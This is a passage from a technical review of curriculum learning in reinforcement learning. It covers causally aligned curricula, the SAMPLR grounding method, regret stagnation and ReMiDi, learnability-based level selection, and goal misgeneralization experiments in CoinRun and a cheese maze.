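with the symbols as in the test for edits. What the agent observes at step i must therefore tell it everything about the past that bears on later rewards. Sokoban is soluble, because the agent's location, the box's location and the box's colour are all the agent needs to know, however it got there. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done also satisfies the condition.

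The original two-step game is not soluble, for much the same reason that Z fails the test. If the agent's first rule was to choose the opposite of H, an open gate in the second source task means that H = 1, but if its first rule was always to choose 0, an open gate gives no information about H. So the best guess depends on the earlier rule. If the agent remembers H and X_1, it doesn't have this problem, and the repaired game is soluble.

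Theorem 3 in the paper applies to soluble target tasks. Let X^(j) be the set of actions for which the edits in source task j pass the test. The curriculum is causally aligned if

- every source task j is aligned with respect to the actions in X^(j), and
- X^(j) ⊆ X^(j+1) for every j before the last.

The second condition means a new source task may add actions to the list but may not drop any. If an action is on the list for source task j, the optimal rule for it there is also optimal in the target task. The action stays on the list for the next source task, so the rule is optimal there too, and further training gives the agent no incentive to change it.

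In the repaired game, the source task that changes the gate is safe only for X_2, while the task that changes the frequency of H = 1 is safe for both actions. The gate task must therefore come first, and that order ends with 1.00. Theorem 3 doesn't apply to the original game, even though that game motivates it. Besides the problem with solubility, the game fails the second condition, because the paper lists only X_1 for one source task and only X_2 for the other, so neither list contains the other.

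### Building a curriculum backwards

The simplest way to make the lists grow is to start with the last action and work towards the first. Li and colleagues turn this into a procedure called FINDCAUSALCURRICULUM. Its inputs are the target task and its causal diagram, and it relies on an existing curriculum generator to produce the source tasks. For a game with H steps (H is now a number, not the variable from the example), it works like this:

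1. Put only the last action, X_H, on the list.
2. Run FINDMAXEDIT to find every variable that the designer may edit without changing the optimal rules for the actions on the list.
3. Have the generator produce a source task by editing some of those variables, and add it to the end of the curriculum.
4. Add the preceding action to the list and return to step 2. Stop after the round in which the list includes all the actions.

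The list grows by one action each time, so the curriculum satisfies Theorem 3 if the target task is solvable. The designer has the most freedom at the beginning and less with each added action. In the two-step Sokoban game, the first source task could put the agent and the box next to the goal just before the final move, but the second may change only their starting positions.

An appendix simplifies step 2 for soluble tasks, where an edit that is safe for one action is also safe for every later action (Theorem 4). The designer therefore only has to check the action most recently added to the list. This can fail in tasks that are not soluble. In the original two-step game, changing how often H = 1 is safe for the first action but reverses the best guess at the second.

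In the resulting Sokoban curriculum, the box starts near the goal and moves further away as the agent improves. This order helps because an agent early in training finds the reward sooner when the box is near the goal, but it doesn't follow from Theorem 3. Edits to the starting positions are safe for every action, so every such source task has the same complete list, and the lists are nested in any order. A curriculum that began with the most distant boxes would also be causally aligned.

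### From an aligned curriculum to an optimal policy

A causally aligned curriculum preserves correct rules, but it may never teach some of them, such as how to steer a box around a corner. Li and colleagues therefore add two conditions in an appendix (Theorem 5). The list for the last source task must include every action in the target task. And for each action X_i, the source tasks that have it on their lists must between them lead the agent through every observation that it would encounter in the target task under the optimal policy:

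Ω(S_i; π*) ⊆ ∪_j Ω^(j)(S_i; π_C)

Ω is again the set of reachable observations, π_C is the policy the agent learns from the curriculum, and the union runs over those source tasks.

A second version of the procedure alternates between generating source tasks and training the agent. It applies this condition by adding the next action only when the existing source tasks have covered all the necessary observations. This fits the usual practice of adapting a curriculum to the agent's progress, whereas FINDCAUSALCURRICULUM fixes the whole curriculum before training starts.

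Li and colleagues acknowledge that designers cannot measure exactly whether the source tasks have covered the required observations, and that the agent may not reach the optimal policy in each source task. Checking coverage is especially difficult because the required observations depend on the optimal policy in the target task, which the designer is trying to find. A cautious designer could try to cover every observation that any policy might reach, but in a large game this would remove much of the curriculum's benefit.

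The theorem also identifies the learned policy as optimal in the last source task, but this doesn't determine what the agent does in situations that task doesn't include. If the box starts next to the goal in the last source task, a policy that is optimal there can still handle a distant box badly. The proof assumes that the agent keeps the rules it learned for distant boxes. A neural network may forget them through lack of practice, even though nothing in the last source task contradicts them.

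Ending the curriculum with the target task avoids most of these problems. The target task contains no edits, so it is aligned for every action, and it includes every observation that the optimal policy leads to. If the agent then trains until its policy is optimal, no theorem about curricula is needed. In that case, a good curriculum speeds up training and provides a starting policy from which the agent will still explore the right actions.

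### Experiments in three games

Li and colleagues tested their approach in three games: the coloured Sokoban game, a maze with a button, and a continuous version of that maze. They used four existing teachers, including Currot. The other three were ALP-GMM, which favours tasks on which the agent's results are changing fastest; PLR (Prioritized Level Replay), which returns to levels from which the agent still seems to have something to learn; and Goal-GAN, which trains a neural network to propose goals of medium difficulty.

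Each teacher ran in two versions, one with all its options and one with a causal filter that removed edits to the colour. For comparison, another agent trained directly in the target task. All results come from five runs with different random seeds. In Sokoban and the first maze, the agents saw the game as images of 84 by 84 pixels and learned with PPO, a common algorithm that limits how far the policy changes in each update. In the continuous maze, they received a short list of numbers and learned with Soft Actor-Critic, another standard algorithm.

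In the Button Maze, the agent has to reach a goal square at the right time. Before it presses the button, the goal flickers between red and green at random, and entering it brings a positive reward only 20% of the time. The rewards in the paper's appendix are 1 for success and −1 for failure, so entering early loses 0.6 on average. According to the main text, once the agent presses the button, the goal turns green and entering it brings a positive reward. The teachers could change the agent's starting location and the goal's colour.

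The formulas in the appendix describe a slightly different game, in which the goal gives a positive reward with a probability of 20% whether or not the agent has pressed the button. Pressing it only makes the colour show whether the reward will be positive. This difference affects how harmful it is to fix the colour. If pressing the button made the reward positive, an agent that could see the button was down would hardly need the colour. If the button only makes the colour informative, fixing the colour removes the one useful signal, and entering the goal always loses 0.6 on average. Wandering loses 0.01 per move, so the agent would do better to wander unless more than 60 moves remained. The results fit the appendix better, because the agents with unfiltered teachers learned nothing useful in this maze.

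The continuous maze is an open area in which the agent can move to any point. Here the teachers could also decide whether the button starts out pressed. Li and colleagues report the share of misaligned source tasks for each unfiltered teacher, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Game | ALP-GMM | PLR | Goal-GAN | Currot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Maze | 88.4% ± 0.4 | 87.3% ± 3.8 | 90.3% ± 0.3 | 88.6% ± 1.0 |
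| Continuous maze | 85.8% ± 0.8 | 83.6% ± 14.5 | 80.6% ± 19.6 | 47.7% ± 32 |

They conclude that most of the source tasks were misaligned in all three games. This is clear for the Button Maze, but Currot's figure for the continuous maze is below one half and very uncertain.

The paper reports performance only as curves, without final scores. In all three games, the agents with unfiltered teachers failed to reach the optimal policy, and in the continuous maze they did worse than the agent that trained directly in the target task, without a curriculum. With the filter, all four teachers produced agents that reached the optimal policy and outperformed the directly trained agent. The curves show the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so with only five runs, one failed run might not show up.

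This is good evidence that the colour edits caused the failures, because the two versions in each comparison use the same teacher, kind of agent and game, and differ only in whether the teacher may change the colour. The filter also leaves the teacher fewer options to search, which could make its job easier. A comparison in which the filter removed a harmless option would have ruled this out. But having more source tasks to choose from wouldn't by itself explain why agents did worse than with no curriculum.

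The experiments provide much less evidence about the order of source tasks. Once the filter has removed the colour, the teachers can change only how the game starts, for example where the agent stands. As long as the agent can see these settings, editing them is safe for every action, so Theorem 3 allows any order. The kind of overwriting seen in the two-step game therefore could not arise. The teachers also chose the order by their own methods, and Li and colleagues report no experiment that puts the same aligned source tasks in different orders. A game like the repaired example, with one edit that is safe for all actions and another that is safe only for later ones, could test whether order matters.

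Li and colleagues also built each game around a misleading colour and supplied the correct causal diagram. The filter had one option to remove, and a designer who knew the game's rules could have removed it without an algorithm. The method has not been tested with a large diagram, with one that contains mistakes, or on tasks where the filter forbids the edits that would make training easiest.

### Later work on curricula

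No independent replication of these experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026, and later work has mostly gone in other directions. Bareinboim and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the curriculum paper, do not include a section on curricula in their long introduction to the field, and they leave transportability to the closing remarks. Cho and colleagues build on the idea of comparing tasks by their causal structure, but their teacher selects tasks with a high "causal misalignment" score, meaning tasks whose structure is still unfamiliar to the agent.

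Curricula can also fail for reasons unrelated to confounding. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, includes an experiment in which agents train on increasingly difficult levels, with the data split equally among the levels. The effect depended strongly on the environment and the learning algorithm. In one task, reaching with a robot arm, the curriculum improved results for all but one of the algorithms. A designer whose curriculum fails therefore can't conclude from the failure alone that an edit was misaligned.

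A newer method, PATH, from *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026), deals directly with the order of tasks. It arranges training environments in a graph and first follows random paths through it, so that the agent encounters a wide variety. It then estimates regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible one, to find parts of the graph that the agent hasn't mastered, and spends more training there. Returning to earlier environments should help an agent that has lost a skill through lack of practice, but it wouldn't help in the two-step game, where the two source tasks reward different first actions for the same value of H. The agent would appear not to have mastered whichever task it had practised less recently, and the teacher would keep sending it back and forth between them.

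## Selecting tasks so that hidden conditions change frequency

PATH and most other current teachers choose tasks by how much the agent still has to learn from them. Even when every task they choose could occur unaltered in the target task, this selection changes how often the agent encounters hidden conditions such as icy roads.

### Teachers that look for regret

Unsupervised environment design (UED), which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, treats a curriculum as a game between a teacher and an agent. The designer leaves some settings of the environment open, such as where the walls of a maze stand or how slippery a road is. Each complete choice of settings, θ, is a level. The teacher picks levels and the agent learns to solve them. The simplest teacher picks levels at random, a method called domain randomization (DR).

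A teacher that looked for the levels on which the agent earns least would soon settle on impossible ones. Most UED teachers therefore look for regret:

Regret(π, θ) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)

Here U_θ(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π on level θ, and π*_θ is the best policy for that level. Regret is zero on an impossible level, because even the best policy fails there, and on a level the agent has mastered. Suppose the teacher maximises regret, the agent minimises it, and they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The agent then has a minimax regret policy, which makes its largest regret on any level as small as possible. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), such an agent can solve every solvable level under certain conditions on the rewards.

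Nobody has the best policy for each level during training, so teachers rely on substitutes for regret. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and compares the two agents' rewards. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced PLR, which scores a level by the agent's latest attempt at it. A common score is positive value loss, which Liu and Chen still use in PATH:

S(θ) = average over steps t of max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) · δ_k, 0)

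The error δ_k is how much better the outcome at step k was than the agent had predicted, and λ sets how quickly the weight on later errors shrinks in the sum. The score counts only outcomes that were better than predicted, on the theory that an agent that did unexpectedly well has something to learn.

The original PLR came with no guarantee about the worst case. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) modified it to obtain one at equilibrium, and the modified version works like this:

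1. With probability 1 − p, the teacher draws a new level at random. The agent plays it without learning from it, and the teacher records a score.
2. With probability p, the teacher draws a level from a store of earlier ones. The agent plays it and learns from it, and the teacher updates the score.
3. When the store is full, a new level replaces the stored level least likely to be replayed, provided that the new one has the higher score.

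Step 2 draws from a mixture of two distributions. One favours levels with high scores, and the other favours levels the agent hasn't played for a while, whose scores may be out of date. From here on, PLR means this modified version.

### When a change of frequency matters

Jiang and colleagues count a curriculum-induced covariate shift as a problem if, after some history h, the best policy under the curriculum differs from the best policy in the target task. Their Equation 3 extends the formula for the expected reward of an action to a whole policy. With P̄(θ) for how often a setting occurs in the target task and P(θ) for how often it occurs in the curriculum, the policy's value in the target task is

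V̄(π | h) = Σ_θ P̄(θ | h) · V(π | h, θ) ∝ Σ_θ P̄(θ) · P(h | θ) · V(π | h, θ)

where V(π | h, θ) is what the policy earns from then on if the setting is θ. The teacher's choices enter only by replacing P̄(θ) with P(θ).

This explains why a shift does no harm when the history reveals the setting. If only θ* could have produced h, Bayes' rule gives it the weight

P̄(θ*) · P(h | θ*) / [P̄(θ*) · P(h | θ*)] = 1

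and the frequency cancels, as it does with P in place of P̄. But if the curriculum never includes θ*, P(θ*) is 0 and the fraction becomes 0/0. The result therefore requires shared support, meaning that every setting with a positive probability in the target task has one in the curriculum too.

If two settings remain possible, the frequencies no longer cancel. The odds between them are

P(θ₁ | h) / P(θ₂ | h) = [P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)] · [P(h | θ₁) / P(h | θ₂)]

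If a teacher makes icy roads nine times as common relative to dry ones, the agent's odds of ice will be nine times too high after every history. Strong evidence can outweigh this error by pushing the likelihood ratio towards zero or infinity, but the odds will still be off by a factor of nine. Jiang and colleagues call a setting that the history leaves uncertain an aleatoric parameter for that history. An example is black ice on a bend the car hasn't reached yet.

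An agent can misjudge how likely a hidden condition is without harm if the same action is best whether or not the condition holds. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) proves a closely related result, that an agent loses nothing from missing information exactly when some action is optimal in almost every state that remains possible.

Li and colleagues' graphical test leads to a similar conclusion when the agent observes the setting directly, because the observation blocks the path from the setting to the reward. The test and Equation 3 disagree when the agent can infer the setting with certainty from other observations. The shift is then allowed under Equation 3 but fails the graphical test, because d-separation doesn't account for this kind of certainty.

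### A choice between two fruits

Jiang and colleagues first demonstrate the problem in a game built on the dungeon game NetHack. The agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open the locked doors between them, and finds an apple and a banana in the last one. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and nothing shows which. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and the wrong fruit earns 0. In the target task, the apple is correct on 70% of levels.

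Always eating the apple earns 3 · 0.7 = 2.1 on average, and always eating the banana earns 10 · 0.3 = 3.0. So always eating the banana is better, even though it is the wrong fruit in 70% of levels. If q is the share of apple levels, the two choices earn 3q and 10(1 − q) on average, which are equal at q = 10/13.

| Share of apple levels | Always apple | Always banana |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (target task) | 2.1 | 3.0 |
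| 77% (10/13) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Raising the share of apple levels by only seven percentage points changes which fruit is the best choice. A teacher that selects levels for high regret will show more apple levels to an agent that always eats the banana, because that agent has a regret of 3 on apple levels and none on banana levels. Once the agent switches to apples, its regret is 10 on banana levels, so the teacher goes back to those.

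The teacher and the agent might converge instead of cycling, but that wouldn't correct the agent's choice. If the agent eats the apple with probability x, its regret is 3(1 − x) on apple levels and 10x on banana levels. These are equal at x = 3/13, which gives the minimax regret policy. The teacher then shows apple levels 10/13 of the time, so both fruits give the same average reward in training and the agent has no incentive to change its policy. In the target task, this policy earns about 2.79 instead of 3.0.

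Each method trained agents for 200 million steps in ten runs. DR used the right frequencies, but its agents rarely got through the rooms, and their average return levelled off at around 1.0. PLR did worst. The share of apple levels in its curriculum fluctuated widely, and its agents never learned to choose the banana consistently. A version of PLR that could choose the rooms but not the correct fruit produced agents that ate the banana whenever they completed a level and also handled more rooms. Letting PLR choose the fruit did less damage when Jiang and colleagues set the target share to 50% or 30%, further from the point where the better fruit changes.

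They attribute the swings to PLR's incentive to maximise regret. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the experiment scored levels by positive value loss, which can rank them in the opposite order to regret. An agent that always eats the banana and expects a return of 3.0 gets 7 more than expected on a banana level and 3 less on an apple level. Positive value loss counts only returns above expectation, so it favours the banana level, even though all of the regret is on the apple level. Either score can change how often hidden conditions occur, but not necessarily in the same direction.

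### Grounding the levels

The version of PLR that succeeded used what Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding. For each level the teacher proposes, the program redraws the aleatoric settings from their target distribution. Those settings then occur at the correct frequencies during training, and the teacher still controls everything else.

This is enough in the fruit game because the correct fruit affects nothing until the last moment, so the agent has no extra skill to practise on apple levels. A driving agent, however, has to learn to handle skids, and it can do that only on icy tracks. With naive grounding, it encounters ice only as often as it would in the target task, so it may drive well on average and still crash on the rare icy day.

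Another possible correction is to let the teacher choose levels freely and weight the agent's experience on each level by P̄(θ)/P(θ). If 90% of the training levels are apple levels, each apple level has a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and each banana level has a weight of 0.3/0.1, or 3. Jiang and colleagues mention an earlier method, OFFER, that uses such weights to correct for biased training data. The weights would restore the right choice of fruit, but they would also reduce the influence of an icy track to its small share in the target task, losing much of the benefit of selecting it.

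### Grounding the updates

Jiang and colleagues' method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the teacher over-represent ice but corrects what the agent learns from it at every step of a replayed level.

1. The agent reaches some situation on the level that the teacher chose, with the history h.
2. A belief model calculates how likely each possible current state s would be, given this history, if the level had come from the target distribution:

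   B(s | h) = Σ_θ′ P̄(s | h, θ′) · P̄(θ′ | h)

   where θ′ stands for the aleatoric settings only.
3. SAMPLR draws a state s′ from this belief.
4. The agent chooses an action. A simulator works out the reward r′ and the next state that this action would produce from s′. Jiang and colleagues call the result a fictitious transition.
5. The agent learns from the fictitious transition instead of the real one. Its prediction error is δ = r′ + γV(next s′) − V(s′), where V is its estimate of future reward. (The paper prints the two V terms with their signs swapped, evidently by mistake.)
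6. At the end of the level, the teacher computes the score from these same errors and updates the store.

The teacher's level thus determines which situations the agent gets into, while the target distribution determines what the agent learns to expect there.

In the driving game, each tile of a track has black ice with probability q, which varies from track to track. In the target task, q follows a Beta(1, 15) distribution, with an average of 1/16, or about 6%. After the car has crossed N₊ icy tiles and N₋ clear ones, the updated distribution of q is Beta(1 + N₊, 15 + N₋). Before each step, a second simulator copies the car's position and motion and uses this updated distribution to redraw the ice on all the tiles that the car hasn't reached.

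On a track where 40% of the tiles are icy, the belief model initially predicts ice on 6% of the tiles. Its prediction rises to 19% after ten tiles, four of them icy, and to 35% after a hundred tiles, forty of them icy. With the correction, the agent can still learn that the track is icy, but its estimate starts from the normal climate and changes only as fast as the evidence justifies.

SAMPLR closely resembles off-belief learning, a method for cooperative games that trains a player as if its partners had followed a known policy up to now. In SAMPLR, the teacher plays the partner's role, and the agent learns as if the teacher had drawn the level from the target distribution.

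#### The guarantee and its assumptions

Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy which is optimal for the corrected training is also optimal for the target distribution, after every history that can occur in training. They also prove a stronger result about rare levels. Training directly on the target distribution, if it comes within ε of the best possible result, ensures only that the policy is within ε on average. On a level that comes up once in a thousand times, it could be worse by as much as 1,000ε. SAMPLR's policy, at equilibrium, satisfies

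Ū_θ(π) ≥ Ū_θ(π′) − ε for every level θ in the target distribution and every other policy π′

The bar in Ū_θ means that the histories come from level θ, but the rewards after them are averaged over what the target distribution makes likely. On an unusually icy track, the guarantee therefore covers only the best driving for someone who knows the climate and has seen the track so far, which may not be the best driving for that track.

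To use SAMPLR, the designer must be able to reset the simulator to any state and must know the target distribution of the aleatoric settings. The first assumption usually holds, since most reinforcement learning takes place in simulators. The second holds in games of chance and may hold where there are good weather records. Otherwise the designer has to estimate the distribution from samples, and Jiang and colleagues warn that a biased estimate, for instance of user demographics, leads to a biased policy.

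The proof also assumes that the agent can base its action on the whole history. The agent in the fruit game can, because its network has a memory. The network that the appendix describes for the driving game has no memory and takes only a single image of the track and dashboard as input. That agent can't distinguish a track on which it has slid ten times from one on which it hasn't slid at all, so it has to drive the same way on both. A teacher that selects icy tracks could therefore still make it too cautious. This means the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the experiment that tests SAMPLR most directly.

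### Black ice on Formula 1 tracks

For that experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on randomly shaped tracks, then tested them on longer, harder ones modelled on Formula 1 circuits. Black ice doesn't show in the image, and the car can neither accelerate nor brake on it. Completing a track earns a total reward of 1,000, minus 0.1 per step. The table gives the average return over ten runs, with standard errors.

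| Ice on the test tracks | DR | PLR | PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% of tiles | 94.7 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% of tiles | −76.3 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% of tiles | −131.1 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

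On the target distribution, both kinds of grounding did equally well. PLR without grounding scored 75 points below naive grounding, a gap more than three times the combined standard error. This gap is the experiment's best evidence that the shift in frequencies did harm. PLR also scored 38 points below DR, but that difference is much less certain because the combined standard error is 31.

SAMPLR's advantage appears on the icier tracks. This makes sense, because under a Beta(1, 15) distribution only about one track in 2,000 has an ice rate above 40%, so agents trained with DR or naive grounding had almost no practice in such conditions. Jiang and colleagues report that the improvement at 40% and 60% ice is significant at p < 0.001. But for the comparison with DR at 40%, the gap is about 100 and the combined error, based on the printed errors, is about 42, which gives a p-value of roughly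 0.04 if each of the ten runs counts as one observation. The test may have counted individual tracks or episodes as observations instead. Every method failed at 80% ice, though SAMPLR did the least badly.

Agents trained with PLR saw less ice than those trained with DR, whereas in the paper's opening example, practice on too many icy roads makes the car overcautious. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ice-free tracks are easier to drive and so offer higher returns, and that estimated regret grows with the return. An agent trained on too little ice should be overconfident. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that a teacher can distort hidden frequencies and that grounding helps, but it contains no example of the excessive caution that motivated the work. It also shows that a designer can't predict the direction of the distortion just from which conditions are hard.

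Grounding takes more computing time because SAMPLR runs two simulators. Each training run took 42 hours, compared with 24 for the other methods. However, the PLR methods learned from half of the episodes, so SAMPLR needed about half as many updates as DR. No independent replication of the driving experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Regret compares the agent with a policy that is perfect for the level at hand. In the fruit game, such a policy always eats the correct fruit, which the agent has no way of doing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits the expected regret accordingly:

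expected regret = (return of the best single policy − return of the agent) + irreducible regret

On the target distribution of the fruit game, a policy that is told which fruit is correct would earn 0.7 · 3 + 0.3 · 10 = 5.1, and the best policy without that information earns 3.0. The irreducible regret is therefore 2.1. An agent that always eats the apple has an expected regret of 3.0, and learning could remove only 0.9 of it.

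If a teacher can't tell which regret the agent could reduce by learning, it may keep choosing levels from which the agent has nothing left to learn. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their example, the teacher can choose ordinary mazes or T-shaped ones. The agent can't see the goal in a T-maze, so it has to guess whether to turn left or right, and earns 1 or −1. Its best strategy against a regret-seeking teacher is to guess at random, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1. In an ordinary maze, reaching the goal earns 0.9, so the regret can't exceed 0.9 even if the agent never gets there. The teacher therefore always chooses T-mazes, and the agent never practises in ordinary mazes, although it could learn to solve all of them.

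Stagnation differs from a harmful shift in frequencies because the agent behaves reasonably in the T-mazes, and the damage occurs in levels that look nothing like them. But it also undermines grounding. As Beukman and colleagues point out, SAMPLR assumes that the curriculum and the target task share support, and a teacher that puts all its probability on T-mazes violates this assumption. Fictitious transitions wouldn't obviously help, because an agent that guesses correctly in a T-maze gets more reward than it expected, even when the transitions are fictitious.

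#### Setting solved levels aside

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, works in rounds.

1. Train the agent with an ordinary regret-seeking teacher until its regret stops falling.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour after every history that could have occurred on the levels the teacher used, and remove those levels.
3. Run a new regret-seeking teacher on the remaining levels. The agent learns only from histories that distinguish them from the earlier ones.
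4. Repeat until no levels are left, or for a set number of rounds.

In the example, the first round deals with the T-mazes and the second with ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that no round raises the worst regret, either across all levels or among the levels not yet used.

They show that minimising the worst regret afresh after every history can go badly wrong. Suppose there are two levels, A and B, and a signal that identifies the level correctly 99% of the time. The agent must then bet $100 on which level it is in. If it follows the signal, it wins $98 on average on either level, $2 less than a policy that knows the level. But if it minimises its worst regret only after seeing the signal, it ignores the evidence about how likely each level is. Because both levels are still possible, it bets on each with equal probability. It then wins nothing on average, and its regret rises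 from $2 to $100.

In one experiment, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The teacher could either show or hide the answer, and the stakes were ten times higher when it was hidden. PLR trained almost entirely on hidden answers, so its agents failed even when the answer was visible, while ReMiDi's agents always chose the visible answer. When the answer was hidden, both were right about once in 64 attempts, no better than guessing. In another experiment, simulated robots learned to walk, but the teacher could replace the walking task with one that required an arbitrary action the robot had no way of knowing. Compared with PLR, ReMiDi raised the average return in ordinary walking from −50 to 257 for one robot and from 126 to 344 for another.

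These are large effects, but Beukman and colleagues designed the tasks to produce irreducible regret and gave the teachers exact rather than estimated regret. They acknowledge that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate, and they expect it to matter more as the estimates improve. ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories are possible on which levels, which is easy to check in a small deterministic game but hard elsewhere.

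ReMiDi doesn't correct hidden frequencies either. In a one-room version of the fruit game, the agent would learn the minimax regret policy, which eats the apple 3/13 of the time, and no later round could change that. With SAMPLR, it would learn to eat the banana. A designer who knows the target distribution and cares about average performance therefore has little reason to accept a minimax regret policy for the hidden settings, though ReMiDi's method for setting levels aside could still be useful.

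### Other ways to choose levels

Some teachers score levels by learnability instead of regret. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by this score, and *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) applies it to training questions for language models. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) interpret the formula as the variance of the agent's result, which lets them extend it to deterministic levels with more than two outcomes.

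Selecting tasks by learnability can also lead to stagnation. An agent that guesses at random in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the maze gets the highest possible learnability score, 0.25, although there is nothing to learn. If the agent always turns left, it solves every maze with the goal on the left and none with the goal on the right, so both kinds score zero. The score therefore works only if the agent stops choosing at random. A training question that omits a necessary fact, so that a language model can only guess between two answers, could also score near the maximum.

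Monette and colleagues also change how the teacher turns scores into probabilities. Their teacher chooses a distribution y over a set of levels to maximise

Σ_θ y(θ) · s(θ) + α · H(y)

where s(θ) is the score and H(y) is the entropy, a measure of how evenly y spreads its probability. The second term stops the teacher from concentrating on one kind of level. The proof that training converges also requires a minimum probability for every level in the set, which would guarantee shared support among those levels. The frequencies can still be wrong. A large α pushes the teacher towards giving all levels equal weight, and this matches the target distribution only if the designer drew the set of levels from it in the first place.

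A designer who doesn't know the target distribution may still have examples from it. *Grounded Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that automatic curricula widen the gap between the tasks a robot practises in simulation and those it meets in the real world. In a later version of the method, *GACL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the robot trains on a reference task from the target domain with probability ε, and otherwise on a task from a regret-seeking teacher. *GACL* reports success rates 6.8% higher than those of earlier methods for a wheeled robot in narrow passages, and 6.1% higher for a four-legged robot in confined spaces. Both tests took place in simulation. The new method also changed how the teacher represents tasks and tracks the robot's progress, so these figures don't isolate the effect of training on reference tasks.

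Mixing in reference tasks limits the shift in hidden frequencies but doesn't remove it. In the fruit game, if the teacher chose only apple levels, the training share of apple levels would be 0.7ε + (1 − ε). The banana would remain the better choice only if this share stayed below 10/13, which requires ε to exceed 10/13. More than three quarters of the training levels would then come from the target task, and the teacher could choose less than a quarter.

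## Generated tasks in which an incidental feature always accompanies the reward

A teacher can choose only among the levels that its generator produces. If the generator puts the reward in the same kind of place on every level, the agent cannot learn from any selection of those levels whether it was rewarded for reaching that kind of place or for something else.

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the player starts at the left, gets past obstacles and monsters, and earns 10 for touching the coin at the right-hand end. Write R for this reward and R′ for an imaginary reward of 10 for reaching the end of the level. The two are equal on the training levels, so a policy earns the same under either, and the learning algorithm would make the same updates. Someone who tried to infer the goal from the training data would write

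P(R | data) / P(R′ | data) = [P(R) / P(R′)] · [P(data | R) / P(data | R′)]

and find that the last ratio is 1. The odds stay where they started, whether the agent trains on a hundred levels or a billion. The choice between the goals then depends on the agent's inductive bias, meaning the tendency of its network and learning algorithm to settle on some rules more readily than others.

This is confounding only in the looser sense, because the generator's rule places the coin at the end of the level and no hidden variable is involved.

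Researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralization. The agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, such as reaching the end of the level. The literature calls that goal a proxy goal, but "stand-in goal" avoids confusion with proxies like the warning light. The reward was correct throughout training, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the feedback as underspecified because it fits more than one goal.

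### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated goal misgeneralization experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin against the right-hand wall, then tested them with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

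An agent that runs right touches some coins by accident, so its score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicted, even when the coin had always been at the end during training, so the coin may have had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found almost no influence. Over 1,000 episodes, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

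The need for a baseline is clearest in a later study, *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023). It reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that cycled at random through three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance over so many levels, but it may have nothing to do with the coin. The trained agent avoids monsters and lava, so it survives to run into more coins. In one level shown in the paper, it jumps endlessly against the final wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Testing the same agent with the coin made invisible gives a better baseline than a script, because the agent's skill stays the same.

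By these figures, an agent loses little reward in training by ignoring the coin. If the coin's position is random in 2% of training levels, and an agent that runs right still touches it in 59% of those, the agent loses at most 0.02 · 0.41 · 10, or about 0.08 out of a possible 10 per level. Yet Langosco and colleagues found that randomising 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and that randomising more reduced it further.

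"Reach the end" is only one of several goals that fit the training levels. The agents learned with PPO, which trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate future reward. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the final wall permeable. In a typical episode the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went straight through all 114 times it got there. The two parts of the agent had apparently learned different stand-in goals, the actor to go right and the critic to be next to the wall.

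### Cheese, colours and keys

In another of the 2022 games, the agent was a mouse in a maze, and during training the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese in the test, the mouse still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Less variation was enough in CoinRun, where Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in it.

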